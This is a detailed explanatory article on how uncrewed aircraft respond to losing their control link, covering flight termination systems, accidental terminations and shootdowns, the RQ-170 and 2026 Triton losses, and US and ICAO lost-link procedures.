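Alauda had wired the relay as "normally closed," so current reached the flight controller unless the kill switch actively interrupted it. A "normally open" relay would have given it the older arrangement, in which the aircraft loses power if the kill switch stops working. The AAIB thought this more acceptable, provided the aircraft stayed over ground the organizers had cleared of people.

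The choice of wiring trades the risk of a flyaway against the risk of an unnecessary crash. Suppose the control link and the kill switch fail independently, each on one flight in 100. With Alauda's wiring, the aircraft flies away only if both fail, which happens on one flight in 10,000. With the other wiring, it almost never flies away, but a failed kill switch alone brings it down on one flight in 100. A builder would naturally prefer Alauda's wiring, while people living nearby would prefer the other. At Goodwood, the shared box made it more likely that both systems would fail on the same flight, so the risk of a flyaway would have been higher than this calculation gives.

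The AAIB preferred that the aircraft activate the kill switch automatically as soon as the link failed, so that no signal would have to reach it and nobody would have to make a decision. Under Alauda's much slower procedure, the pilot was to repeat "DARK" over the radio while spotters looked for people in danger, try to reconnect by moving closer or around obstacles, and only then call "kill."

There was no time for this. The aircraft would take 2.02 seconds to fall from the maximum permitted height of 20 meters and would keep moving forward as it fell. A 45-meter buffer zone separated the display area from a further 30-meter strip in front of the viewing platform. The table shows how long the crew would have had to stop the motors if the aircraft lost its link at the edge of the display area while heading for the guests. The first two rows match the AAIB's figures, and the last applies the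 same method to the highest speed in the video.

| Speed | Distance traveled while falling | Time to act, to stay within the buffer | Time to act, to fall short of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s (CAA limit) | 22 m | 2.1 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 16.7 m/s (maximum in Alauda's safety case) | 34 m | 0.7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 25 m/s (fastest on the accident flight) | 50 m | none | 1.0 second |

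European guidance assumes a reaction time of two seconds, which leaves almost no margin even at the CAA's limit. An automatic cutoff would also need a timeout well under two seconds to be useful here, so a brief signal fade could have triggered it and destroyed the aircraft.

The flight at Goodwood ended quickly because the battery ran out. The AAIB also describes how operators in Latvia lost control of a 25-kilogram experimental airplane in May 2020, when it had enough fuel to fly for 90 hours. At its speed of about 70 kilometers per hour, it could have flown some 6,300 kilometers in still air. The airspace around Riga's airport closed during the search, and the airplane was found in a forest 13 days after take-off.

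The AAIB made 15 recommendations after Goodwood. It asked the CAA to set a minimum standard for safety systems on aircraft that need its authorization, and to examine in detail any onboard system that an operator relies on to prevent serious harm. It also asked for data recorders, and for operators to submit radio surveys when a safety system depends on a radio link. Alauda reported that it had reviewed its operation and introduced a formal system for managing safety.

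### Termination by mistake

Ending a flight when the termination system's own equipment fails is the safe response over a test range, but it will sometimes destroy a healthy aircraft. Lockheed Martin lost its only Polecat, an experimental flying wing with a 90-foot span, this way on 18 December 2006. The flight termination equipment on the ground failed, which activated the aircraft's automatic termination mode and caused it to crash.

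The Global Hawk lost in California on 29 March 1999 received and carried out a termination command sent as a test from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Staff there were checking their equipment for a later flight and did not know that a Global Hawk was already flying within range of their transmitter. The aircraft's altitude increased that range, since an aircraft at 12,000 meters can have a clear line of sight to a ground antenna about 450 kilometers away. An independent termination link was no protection, because the signal was genuine but came from the wrong place. The ranges needed to coordinate their transmissions, and a code unique to each flight would have made the test signal harmless.

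The Fire Scout came close to a similar loss when an operator's headset cord pressed the space bar on the control station aboard the frigate USS Halyburton, starting the self-destruct countdown. The space bar acted as an "Enter" key for whichever window was selected, according to a Pentagon test report quoted by CDR Salamander (2011), a naval blogger. The full self-destruct procedure has several steps, and the helicopter survived, according to Fox News' *Single keystroke nearly self-destructs unmanned Navy copter*. The test report also found that deleting a target from a list during flight broke the control link, so the crew had to follow an emergency procedure to regain control.

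A countdown or a second confirmation protects against a stray keystroke, and a ship's crew flying over open sea usually has time for the delay. The Goodwood crew had two seconds or less before the aircraft left its buffer, too little time for such a delay. A confirmation step would not have saved the Polecat either, because its termination mode activated automatically.

### Shooting down one's own aircraft

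A missile can stop a runaway aircraft even when everything on board has failed, because it does not depend on the aircraft's receiver, relays or software. Using one requires an armed aircraft within reach, enough time to send it, and an acceptable place for the wreckage to fall. The Navy and Air Force had the aircraft and the time when they chased the Hellcat in 1956, but their rockets missed.

Conditions for a shootdown were better in 2009, when the Reaper was over remote country and the F-15E carried a guided missile. An Air Force spokesman said in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* that the order was "only made after exhausting all options" to regain control. Commanders had to decide before the Reaper reached the Tajik border. Waiting longer might have allowed the controller to recover the link without a missile strike, since the link did return, but it could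 also have put an armed US aircraft into Tajik airspace with nobody controlling it.

Commanders had a harder choice when the Fire Scout helicopter flew toward Washington. Admiral James Winnefeld, who commanded the air defense of North America, was watching the flight. He said they could let it cross the capital region, hope it ran out of fuel over a farmer's field, or shoot it down and risk harming people below, according to CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*. F-16 fighters were about to take off when the operators regained control. Despite the CBS headline, Winnefeld told reporters that the military was "not close" to firing, according to Space Daily. At its estimated speed, the helicopter had 35 minutes left, so commanders could reasonably wait for the second control station. Winnefeld also said that the F-16 was too fast for some missions over the United States and that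 he was considering a slower aircraft.

Ukraine had to decide whether to shoot down one of its own drones over its capital. Drone Wars UK lists the aircraft, a Turkish-made armed Bayraktar TB2, as "shot down after control lost" over Kyiv on 4 May 2023.

Shooting down an aircraft also depends on knowing where it is and reaching it in time. The Airspeeder's flight lasted seven minutes and ten seconds, which was too short for a fighter to reach it. The Shadow flew for perhaps eight hours, but the Army was searching for wreckage in Arizona and did not learn that the aircraft had reached Colorado until the hiker found it.

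## Link loss in contested airspace: the RQ-170 in 2011 and the Triton in 2026

Over hostile territory, an enemy with a jammer may break the control link and so choose when and where the lost-link response begins. Nobody was trying to do this in the Arizona, Maryland and Sussex cases, but it may have happened in two American losses in or near Iran. Iran captured an RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011, and a Navy MQ-4C Triton crashed on 9 April 2026 after flying over the Persian Gulf. Neither loss has a publicly established cause.

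### How an enemy can use a predictable response

If air traffic controllers can predict how an aircraft will respond to a lost link, an enemy can too, and can wait for it. An aircraft that loiters is easier to shoot at, and one that returns home may reveal the location of its base to a radar operator. Jamming the link can let people on the ground capture an aircraft programmed to land in place, or bring down one programmed to terminate its flight. Continuing the planned route probably gives the enemy the least advantage, because jamming then doesn't change where the aircraft goes, and an aircraft that records its images on board may still complete its mission.

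An enemy could learn an aircraft's lost-link behavior by watching it. At Nogales, controllers based their expectations on the aircraft's earlier link losses, and a hostile radar operator could do the same. Any receiver in range can also pick up transponder code 7400, which signals a lost link, so an enemy can use it to confirm that jamming has worked. A crew can switch the transponder off near an enemy, but that also hides the aircraft from civil controllers.

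The crew can keep the contingency route secret without surprising friendly controllers by changing it for each flight and giving them the new route over a secure line. Picking at random between two routes halves an ambusher's chance of waiting under the right one. But if the choice doesn't reach the controllers, they have to keep both routes clear, which is a burden in airspace that airliners also use.

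Spoofing, the transmission of imitation satellite-navigation signals, can make a receiver calculate the wrong position. While the control link works, a remote pilot may notice that the camera shows the wrong coastline and take over. Once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer see the error or correct it. A drone returning home steers until its calculated position matches the stored position of home, so if the calculated position is 10 kilometers east of the true one, the drone will arrive 10 kilometers west of home.

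### The rival accounts of the RQ-170

The RQ-170 Sentinel is a stealthy flying wing built by Lockheed Martin. In early December 2011, Iran announced that it had captured one near Kashmar, in the country's northeast, and said it had detected the aircraft 225 kilometers from the Afghan border. US officials first said they had lost a drone on a mission over western Afghanistan, then acknowledged that it belonged to the CIA. President Obama asked for it back, and Iran refused.

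Iran's government said that its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the RQ-170 and landed it. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that the Iranians had jammed the satellite and ground control signals, leaving the aircraft on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions. He said it landed in Iran because its software calculated that it had reached its home base in Afghanistan. In his account, the lost-link response made the capture possible, because jamming the signals made the aircraft head for home, which let the Iranians misdirect it with false positions.

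The RQ-170 may not have responded that way. The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026) describes what the outlet understood in 2011, that the aircraft would orbit until the link returned or the fuel ran out. It would not land by itself at its base, because wind and other traffic made that too uncertain. If this is right, there was no stored landing for false signals to redirect, and the Iranians would have needed some other way to command one. Taking over a control link is much harder than jamming it. But the real procedure is secret, so the objection isn't conclusive.

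American aeronautical engineers raised a different objection, that the RQ-170 steered mainly by inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own measured movements and needs no outside signal. A good inertial system drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour. After five hours, a five-mile gap between the satellite and inertial positions is believable, but software that compares them can reject a hundred-mile gap. The Iranian account can therefore be true only if the aircraft relied too heavily on satellites or the false signals were good enough to pass the comparison.

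The aircraft's intended location also matters. If its mission was over Afghanistan, something took it deep into Iran. If the CIA was using it to watch Iranian nuclear sites, as American newspapers reported, nobody had to divert it there.

The usual American explanation was a malfunction. A senior official, speaking anonymously, said there was no sign of hostile fire. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, later said the aircraft had a problem and landed where it wasn't supposed to. Any malfunction would have to be consistent with the condition of the aircraft Iran displayed, which another US military official called "virtually intact." Some officials said it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled and painted it.

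Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, a US think tank, thought the intact airframe ruled out an engine or navigation failure, leaving an electronic attack or "a glitch in the command-and-control system." His inference seems too strong, because a flying wing that runs out of fuel with its controls working can glide, and it might well hit flat ground at a shallow angle and break into a few large pieces. An aircraft programmed to orbit until its fuel ran out would end its flight in much the same way.

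Iran could also have jammed the link without controlling the aircraft afterward. This explanation combines the jamming in the Iranian account with the uncontrolled descent in the American one, and it requires fewer assumptions than the claim that Iran guided the aircraft to a landing. In February 2013 Iran released video that it said came from the drone. If genuine, the video shows that Iran could read the drone's stored data, but not how the aircraft came down. The US government has not published a cause for the loss.

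### What spoofing experiments have shown

In June 2012, six months after the RQ-170's capture, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin tested spoofing on their own small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico. While the drone was hovering automatically, they sent it false GPS signals that made it appear to be rising. The autopilot descended to compensate, and a safety pilot had to take over. In a 2014 paper, the group described the result as capture and "rudimentary control."

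The test showed that false signals can push an aircraft in a chosen direction, but landing one intact at a chosen place is much harder. The Texas group worked at short range, on a drone whose position they knew and whose receiver used civil GPS. Civil signals had a public format and carried nothing to prove where they came from. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which an enemy can jam but cannot easily imitate. A spoofer also has to know where the target is, and the RQ-170's shape is meant to hide it from radar. The engineer's story is therefore possible in principle, but the experiment doesn't show that Iran could locate an RQ-170, deceive its receiver and land it intact.

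### What the public record shows about the Triton

The MQ-4C Triton is a naval derivative of the Global Hawk. It cruises at around 50,000 feet, can fly for about 24 hours, and costs just over $238 million. On 9 April 2026, two days after the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire, one finished a patrol of about three hours over the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz and appeared to be heading back to Naval Air Station Sigonella, in Sicily.

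Most of what is known about the next few minutes comes from public flight-tracking websites, which collect transponder signals from receivers on the ground. According to *Navy MQ-4C Triton's Fate Unknown After Disappearing From Flight Tracking* (Trevithick, 2026), the Triton had just entered Saudi airspace when it suddenly turned northeast, toward Iran, and began to descend. The Aviationist reported that it dropped from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes before the signal disappeared.

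The Navy confirmed the crash on 14 April in one line of an accident summary, which read "MQ-4C crashed, no injury to personnel", and withheld the location (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed*). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An MQ-4C crashed on 9 April | Navy summary of 14 April |
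| It sent code 7700, a general emergency | Public flight tracking, reported by several outlets |
| It first sent code 7400, lost link | Reported by The Aviationist; unconfirmed, according to Trevithick |
| It descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes | Public flight tracking |
| It turned toward Iran | Public flight tracking |
| Where it came down | Not published |

The claim that the Triton sent code 7400 has the weakest support of the tracking claims. Trevithick mentioned the code but referred readers to The Aviationist's article. SOFX's *Navy MQ-4C Triton Crashes Over Persian Gulf* states it as fact, but gives the same altitudes as The Aviationist and likewise says the code then "reportedly" switched to 7700. Several later stories may therefore rest on one observation. Misbar's fact-checking team reports 7700 in *U.S. Reconnaissance Drone Declares Emergency, Disappears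 From Radar* (2026). If the Triton never sent 7400, its control link may have been working, and the crew may have been flying the descent themselves.

The same kind of tracking had led to a false alarm that winter. On 22 February another Triton sent the emergency code 7700 and disappeared from the tracking websites, though they showed no rapid descent. Rumors spread that it had crashed in the Gulf of Oman. A US official told Trevithick's publication that this was "not true," and the tracking site Flightradar24 said it had followed the aircraft back to a base in the United Arab Emirates.

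The reported descent is probably more reliable than the reported turn, because a transponder normally gets altitude from air pressure but usually gets position from satellite navigation, and jamming is common around the Gulf. The point where the signal stopped is a poor guide to the crash site, because the Triton may have dropped out of range. A receiver at sea level can have a clear line of sight to an aircraft at 52,000 feet from about 515 kilometers away, but only from about 220 kilometers if the aircraft is at 9,500 feet.

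### Whether the descent fits a lost-link response

The Triton descended 42,500 feet in just under 15 minutes, at just over 2,800 feet per minute. Continuing its route, loitering or returning home would not explain this descent. Its home base at Sigonella was more than 3,000 kilometers away, and a jet burns more fuel at low altitude. A diversion to a nearby runway would explain a descent, but the Emirates base used in February lay to the southeast, and the tracked turn was to the northeast.

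The RQ-170's lost-link logic was to orbit until the link returned. The Aviationist suggested that if the Triton followed the same logic, it had not simply lost its link. The comparison is weak because aircraft of the Global Hawk family can land automatically, so a Triton may have a stored route to a runway. The conclusion still seems right, since neither orbiting nor returning to a runway should put a healthy aircraft in the sea.

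A lost-link altitude set too low, as at Nogales, could explain part of the track, because the aircraft would have descended soon after the link failed. But it should then have leveled off and kept flying, so a second failure would still be needed to explain the crash.

Engine failure alone fits the tracked descent only loosely. If the Triton can glide 25 feet forward for every foot of height and flies at 300 knots, it would lose about 1,200 feet per minute and take 35 minutes to descend as far as it did in 15. At the same speed, the tracked descent averages roughly one foot down for every 11 forward, which is steeper than a good glide but far from a free fall. An aircraft might descend like this because of structural damage or in a deliberate emergency descent. The descent could also have started gently and ended steeply, which the average would not show.

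The reported sequence of codes would fit a failure on the aircraft that disabled the link first and flight soon afterward. In Turkey in 2017, a Predator's lost satellite link was probably the first sign that its flight controls had failed. A similar failure seems the most likely explanation for the Triton, although the original cause could have been a defect or damage from outside. The aircraft may have turned because it was following a stored emergency route meant to keep the wreckage off Saudi soil, or because it could no longer hold its heading.

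After the Navy confirmed the crash, The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026) described equipment failure as more likely than jamming, but did not rule out that US fighters had shot the aircraft down after operators could not regain control. Autonomy Global, a trade publication, reported that unnamed Israeli sources suspected Iran had used electronic warfare equipment supplied by China or Russia. Jamming could explain a 7400 code, but to bring the aircraft down, Iran would also have had to defeat its navigation or its stored lost-link response.

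Trevithick found no indication of hostile fire, though Iran is capable of it. In 2019 it shot down a Navy RQ-4A, a forerunner of the Triton, with a missile and promptly displayed the wreckage. A fault is also plausible. Defense Daily's *MQ-4C Approved For Initial Use Despite Deficiencies That Could Prevent Mission Success* reports that Pentagon auditors criticized the Navy for declaring the Triton ready for initial use with several important deficiencies uncorrected. However, nothing ties those deficiencies to this crash.

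### The Navy's changing entries

The official record became less clear over the summer. In its 9 June summary, Naval Safety Command (2026) listed two MQ-4C accidents in flight: the crash of 9 April and a 27 April accident in which the aircraft was damaged but "landed safely." By 11 August, Naval Safety Command had removed the 9 April entry and changed the 27 April entry to say that the aircraft had crashed. The 25 August summary has the same wording. Naval Safety Command did not explain the change or give a cause in any of these summaries.

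A clerk may have merged the two entries by mistake, keeping the date of one and the outcome of the other. The Navy may instead have reclassified the April loss as a combat loss, which would point toward enemy action. Flying in a war zone would probably not be enough to justify that change, because an earlier Navy accident list included four entries that matched known incidents from the USS Truman carrier group's combat deployment, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*. Reclassification would also not explain why an aircraft listed as landing safely in June's summary was listed as crashed in August's.

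The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, includes one MQ-4C Triton among 81 aircraft lost or damaged in operations against Iran. Despite its title, the list also covers friendly fire and aircraft that US forces destroyed themselves, so the Triton's inclusion doesn't show that Iran brought it down. The report gives a date and a source for at least one loss of every other type, but its entry for the Triton gives no date, source or cause.

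### Reports of NATO drones over the Black Sea

Russian media have also reported repeated communication trouble on the RQ-4D Phoenix, NATO's version of the Global Hawk, which flies from Sigonella. On 20 November 2026 the state news site Vesti said that one had lost contact over the Black Sea for the fifth time that year. *Разведывательный дрон НАТО снова потерял связь над Черным морем* ("NATO reconnaissance drone loses contact over the Black Sea again") (Mamonova, 2026) relies on the state news agency TASS, which cited an unnamed source in air traffic services. Nothing in the article comes from NATO or a named observer, and Russian state media have an interest in making NATO's patrols look unreliable.

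If the report is accurate, the flight was uneventful. The drone signaled a communication problem, then kept flying back and forth over the southern part of the sea at an altitude of about 18 kilometers. After the earlier incidents, according to Mamonova, the aircraft landed at Sigonella. This behavior would fit a lost-link response that continues the mission, but the article does not give the transponder code. If the code was 7600, for voice radio failure, rather than 7400, for lost link, the control link was still working.

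## Rules for lost link in civil airspace

A pilot who sends code 7600 for a failed radio has a detailed rule to follow. US regulation 14 CFR 91.185 covers flights under instrument flight rules (IFR), in which the pilot flies by instruments along a route and at an altitude that a controller has approved. Pilots call that approval a clearance. If the weather is good enough to fly by sight, a pilot without a radio stays in clear air and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise the route depends on what the controller last said, according to the *Code of Federal Regulations*:

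1. **Assigned.** The pilot flies the route in the last clearance.
2. **Vectored.** If the controller was steering the aircraft by giving it headings, the pilot flies straight from the point of failure to the place those headings were meant to lead. This may be a fix (a named point on the chart), a route or an airway.
3. **Expected.** Without an assigned route, the pilot flies the one the controller said to expect.
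4. **Filed.** If the controller had not mentioned a route either, the pilot flies the one in the flight plan.

A pilot who loses radio contact flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one the controller assigned, the minimum for instrument flight on that part of the route, and any altitude the controller said to expect later. Under the FAA's *Section 4. Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, part of its manual for pilots, the pilot makes this comparison separately for each segment of the route. Suppose a controller has assigned 8,000 feet and mentioned no other altitude, and the next three segments have minimums of 6,000, 10,000 and 7,000 feet. The pilot flies the first at 8,000, climbs to 10,000 for the second, and returns to 8,000 for the third.

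The rule also covers when to leave a fix and when to descend. A clearance often ends at a fix short of the airport, with a time at which the pilot can expect a further clearance. According to the FAA's one-page chart *Loss of Communications under IFR (14 CFR 91.185)*, if the approach to the runway doesn't begin at that fix, the pilot leaves at the expected time, flies to a fix where an approach does begin, and starts descending as close as possible to the arrival time calculated from the flight plan. A pilot who reaches the second fix at 2:50 with a calculated arrival time of 3:02 waits there for 12 minutes.

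The rule for radio failure works because the pilot and the controller have the same information. Both know the last clearance, the flight plan and the time, which together determine what the rule requires the pilot to do. The controller can therefore work out where the aircraft will be at any given time and keep other traffic away, and the pilot can rely on the controller to do so. The method breaks down if they remember the last exchange differently, for example because the radio failed halfway through it.

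### A pilot who can telephone but cannot steer

Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* points out that code 7600 implies that the pilot can still control the aircraft. The radio-failure rule also depends on that control, which a remote pilot loses when the link fails.

*Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA study of large cargo drones by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, expects the remote pilot's radio calls to travel through the aircraft over the control link. If so, losing the link would cut off both the pilot's control of the aircraft and the normal voice channel. The telephone may then be the pilot's only way to talk to the air traffic controller.

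Once the remote pilot reaches the controller, the controller has less to infer than with an airliner whose radio has failed, because the pilot can read out the stored route. But neither of them can change that route while the link is down, and no one is aboard to hear a broadcast instruction. When a crewed aircraft's radio fails, a controller can sometimes still get an instruction to the crew. The FAA tells controllers to broadcast clearances by any available means, including the voice channel of navigation beacons, and a pilot who hears one can obey it.

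The radio-failure rule also relies on the pilot remembering what the controller has said, such as "expect 10,000 feet" or the name of the fix at the end of a turn. The computer on an uncrewed aircraft has only what the remote pilot has entered. Suppose a controller turns an aircraft northeast to join an arrival route, and the remote pilot commands the new heading but doesn't enter the fix where the route begins. If the link fails during that leg, the controller expects the aircraft to fly straight to the fix, but it may hold its heading indefinitely or turn back to its old route. For the aircraft to follow 91.185, the remote pilot would have to enter every such detail within seconds of hearing it, which is hard to do in a busy area.

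The option of landing in clear weather is even harder for a drone to copy. A pilot on board can look for an airport, see other traffic and read light signals from the tower, but a drone would need sensors and software for each of these tasks.

### What the controller does on seeing 7400

Until 2016, a drone that lost its link over the United States normally sent transponder code 7600, the same code an airliner sends when its radio fails. The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to controllers, reserved code 7400 for lost link from 11 October that year. Some drones, including the Global Hawk, could not yet send the new code. The notice told controllers that the Global Hawk would continue to send 7600 and that they should treat it the same way as a drone sending 7400.

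The instruction is now in the main controllers' manual, FAA Order JO 7110.65. According to the FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, a controller who sees 7400 should:

1. find the aircraft's lost-link procedure in its special airworthiness certificate or its Certificate of Waiver or Authorization;
2. coordinate with other controllers as required, so that the aircraft can carry out the procedure;
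3. tell the supervisor or controller in charge when feasible, so that they can record the event;
4. turn to the manual's emergency chapter if the aircraft departs from its procedure or something else seems wrong.

A lost link is therefore not an emergency in itself, as long as the aircraft behaves as its paperwork describes. Under the paragraph cited in the fourth step, controllers who are unsure whether a situation is an emergency should handle it as one.

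A Certificate of Waiver or Authorization is an FAA permission for a particular operator's flights, and its lost-link procedure applies only to those flights. According to the 2016 notice, a procedure should contain at least a route, orbit points, altitudes, communication arrangements, and places to end the flight if the operator can't recover the aircraft. The notice noted that procedures would differ by aircraft and operation, and called for them to be available at the controller's position "in their simplest form."

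Looking up an aircraft's lost-link procedure takes time. A small cargo plane at 160 knots covers 8 nautical miles in three minutes, and controllers normally keep aircraft on longer routes 5 nautical miles apart. If the search takes three minutes, the aircraft could turn into another's path before the controller finds the page. The page may also be wrong. At Nogales, a controller following the first step in today's rules would have prepared for the holds in the authorization rather than the route stored on the aircraft.

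Some link failures also don't trigger the code. The 2016 notice defined lost link as the failure of either the uplink or the downlink, but an aircraft that loses only its downlink still receives heartbeats, so nothing triggers it to send 7400. The controller learns of the problem only if the pilot calls.

Other countries adopted transponder code 7400 later. The UK CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026) added it to British controllers' list of special codes from 7 May 2026, although Britain's code allocation plan had already reserved it for lost link.

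### DO-400, a standard procedure from take-off to landing

RTCA is a US organization in which companies and government agencies write technical standards for aviation. Its *Guidance Material* (2023), known as DO-400, sets out standard lost-link procedures for uncrewed aircraft on IFR flight plans in nearly all US airspace, from taxiing to landing. It excludes helicopters, small drones under the FAA's Part 107 rules, recreational drones and emergencies. It therefore does not cover a drone with a lost link and a failing engine, as at Nogales.

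DO-400 is guidance, and Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* noted that the FAA would have to consider it formally before it became official. The drafting group included manufacturers, communications companies, the FAA and NASA. Martin Koschel, a member from the drone company Reliable Robotics, wrote that the group started from the principle that other pilots and controllers must be able to predict what the aircraft will do.

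The fullest public description comes from Sakakeeny and colleagues. DO-400 divides a lost-link event into stages that Cavan Solutions, a contractor, had worked out for the FAA in 2020:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Decision time | The link gets worse, and the aircraft waits to see whether it recovers |
| T0 | The aircraft declares lost link and sends 7400 |
| T0 to T1 | It usually continues on its current route while controllers move other traffic |
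| T1 | It begins the main part of its response, such as a diversion, a hold or the rest of the planned route |
| T2 | The link returns, if it returns at all |
| T2 to T3 | The remote pilot and the controller agree how the aircraft will rejoin its flight plan |
| T3 | The event is over |

The stage from T0 to T1 sets how long an aircraft waits before its first maneuver, a question George Mason students raised in 2012. The aircraft flies predictably during this time, and the controller knows that a turn may follow. The stage from T2 to T3 covers intermittent links. The event doesn't end when the signal returns, so the aircraft shouldn't turn back to its mission before the controller knows about it.

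A 2020 working paper for a panel of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, proposed a decision time of 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and four minutes elsewhere. At 150 knots near an airport, an aircraft covers 1.25 nautical miles in 30 seconds. In cruise at 160 knots it covers almost 11 in four minutes, and a jet at 450 knots covers 30. These timeouts are much longer than those on most small drones. They suit an aircraft already flying a route that the controller has approved, because it does what the controller expects while it waits. A four-minute wait is less suitable for an aircraft on a temporary heading, which may be flying toward traffic that the controller meant to turn it away from.

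DO-400 gives separate instructions to the aircraft, the remote pilot and the controller for eight phases: preflight, taxi, take-off, departure, the long middle part of the flight, arrival and approach, landing, and post-flight. Sakakeeny and colleagues summarize the aircraft's steps for an arrival from another airport:

1. It continues to the end of its last clearance.
2. If it is already on a standard arrival route, a published path into a busy area, it completes that route.
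3. It flies to the initial approach fix, the point where the published approach in its flight plan begins.
4. It flies the approach and lands.

An aircraft that has not joined an arrival route skips the second step and goes directly from the end of its clearance to the initial approach fix.

Suppose a cargo drone is cleared to a fix 80 miles from its destination, and its flight plan names an approach. The link fails 20 miles before the fix. The aircraft sends transponder code 7400, continues to the fix, flies directly to the initial approach fix, and lands. A controller who has the flight plan can predict that path without knowing who built or operates the aircraft.

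The steps are close to those of 91.185: the aircraft follows its last clearance, then its flight plan. But the summary omits the routes and altitudes a controller has told a pilot to expect, which make up most of the information an aircraft would have trouble retaining. It also doesn't have the aircraft wait for its calculated arrival time. The ICAO working paper is otherwise similar for arrivals but includes a holding pattern. Holding uses fuel, but it gives controllers time to clear the approach before the aircraft descends.

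At many busy airports, arrival routes and approaches don't connect. Controllers normally give each aircraft headings from one to the other, timed to fit it into the landing sequence. An aircraft that has lost its link can't receive headings, so DO-400 has it fly straight from the arrival route to the approach, and controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way.

On most instrument approaches, the pilot must see the runway by a certain height or climb away. Because an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board, Sakakeeny and colleagues assume it needs a Category III instrument landing system, the only certified kind that can guide an aircraft to the runway in zero visibility. When they wrote, regulators had certified this system only for crewed aircraft, so an uncrewed aircraft that followed DO-400 exactly could reach the runway with no approved way to land.

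### ICAO and the November 2026 deadline

DO-400 applies only in US airspace, but a cargo drone flying from Texas to Mexico needs rules that both countries recognize. ICAO publishes such rules as annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. ICAO expects member countries to apply them or formally notify it of any differences.

The lost-link provisions are spread over several annexes issued at different times. ICAO's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2021), Volume VI of Annex 10, covers the control link. It formally took effect in July 2021, but countries had until 26 November 2026 to apply it. Part IV of Annex 6, on operating remotely piloted aircraft internationally, followed in 2024 with the same deadline.

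According to Eugenio Diotalevi's *Report of the IFATCA Representative* (2026), ICAO's Air Navigation Commission then recommended postponing Part IV of Annex 6 to November 2030 because the other rules on remotely piloted aircraft would take so long to process. Diotalevi represents IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, on ICAO's panel for these aircraft. *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (Council of the EU, 2026) shows that European governments planned to support the postponement at the session ending on 2 April, so it probably passed. The same document lists no postponement of the volume on the control link.

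| Provision | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 10, Volume IV, Amendment 92 | Code 7400 | Planned to apply from 26 November 2026 |
| Annex 10, Volume VI | The control link | Due to apply from 26 November 2026 |
| Annex 6, Part IV | International operators | Commission recommended November 2030 |
| Changes to several other annexes and manuals | Air traffic procedures, interception, collision avoidance | Panel approved them in March 2026; review continues |

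Code 7400, in the first row, gives controllers a common signal for lost link. *Summary of Amendments Amendment 92 to Annex 10 Vol IV* (2026), from Fiji's aviation authority (CAAF), lists the new wording, under which the code identifies a remotely piloted aircraft "in a lost C2 Link state." The wording refers readers to the volume on the control link for details.

The rules for what the aircraft does after sending the code are less settled. Unmanned Airspace reported in 2026 that ICAO was still finalizing its provisions for air traffic management and for control link procedures. A controller in one country may therefore recognize 7400 from a foreign drone but still have to ask which route it will fly.

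As part of the panel's work, Diotalevi led a stress test to check whether the new rules were complete and understandable. It found mostly minor gaps. But at ICAO's request, the test was a tabletop exercise that assumed the rules were safe, so it is weak evidence that an aircraft following them would be safe in traffic.

Diotalevi also helped lead a group on interception, in which a military jet flies up to an aircraft to identify it or lead it away. The existing rules depend heavily on visual signals between two pilots, such as rocking the wings, which nobody is aboard an uncrewed aircraft to see. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system may also still be working after the link fails and could steer it away from the jet. The group's changes would warn military pilots of this and add a standard radio phrase, "LOST C2 LINK", for when the people involved share no language. Rules like these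 would have been useful in 2010, when F-16s prepared to take off after the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter.

ICAO is also trying to make lost links rarer by setting a minimum performance standard for the control link in each area of airspace. Diotalevi warns that delays on the link could force controllers to leave more space around remotely piloted aircraft, especially near airports. He would regard that as a "major defeat" for the panel, which had assumed that controllers could handle these aircraft like any other aircraft.

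### Part 108 and flights beyond the pilot's sight

DO-400 and ICAO's rules mainly concern large aircraft that use airports. Most commercial drones in the United States are small and fly under the FAA's Part 107, which requires the pilot or a chain of observers to keep them in sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that operators who want to fly farther need an individual waiver. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace those waivers with a general rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, such as deliveries and pipeline inspections.

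In 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose the Part 108 rule. The agency missed that deadline and published its proposal on 7 August 2025, which made the final rule due by 7 December 2026. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. It was still there on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted in July that the content of the final version was not public, so operators don't yet know what it will require after a lost link.

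The arrival steps in DO-400 would not help a delivery drone much, because it has no published approach to a customer's garden and usually no IFR flight plan. It needs a response like those in ArduPilot or PX4. A controller may also never see the drone, because most small drones carry no transponder.

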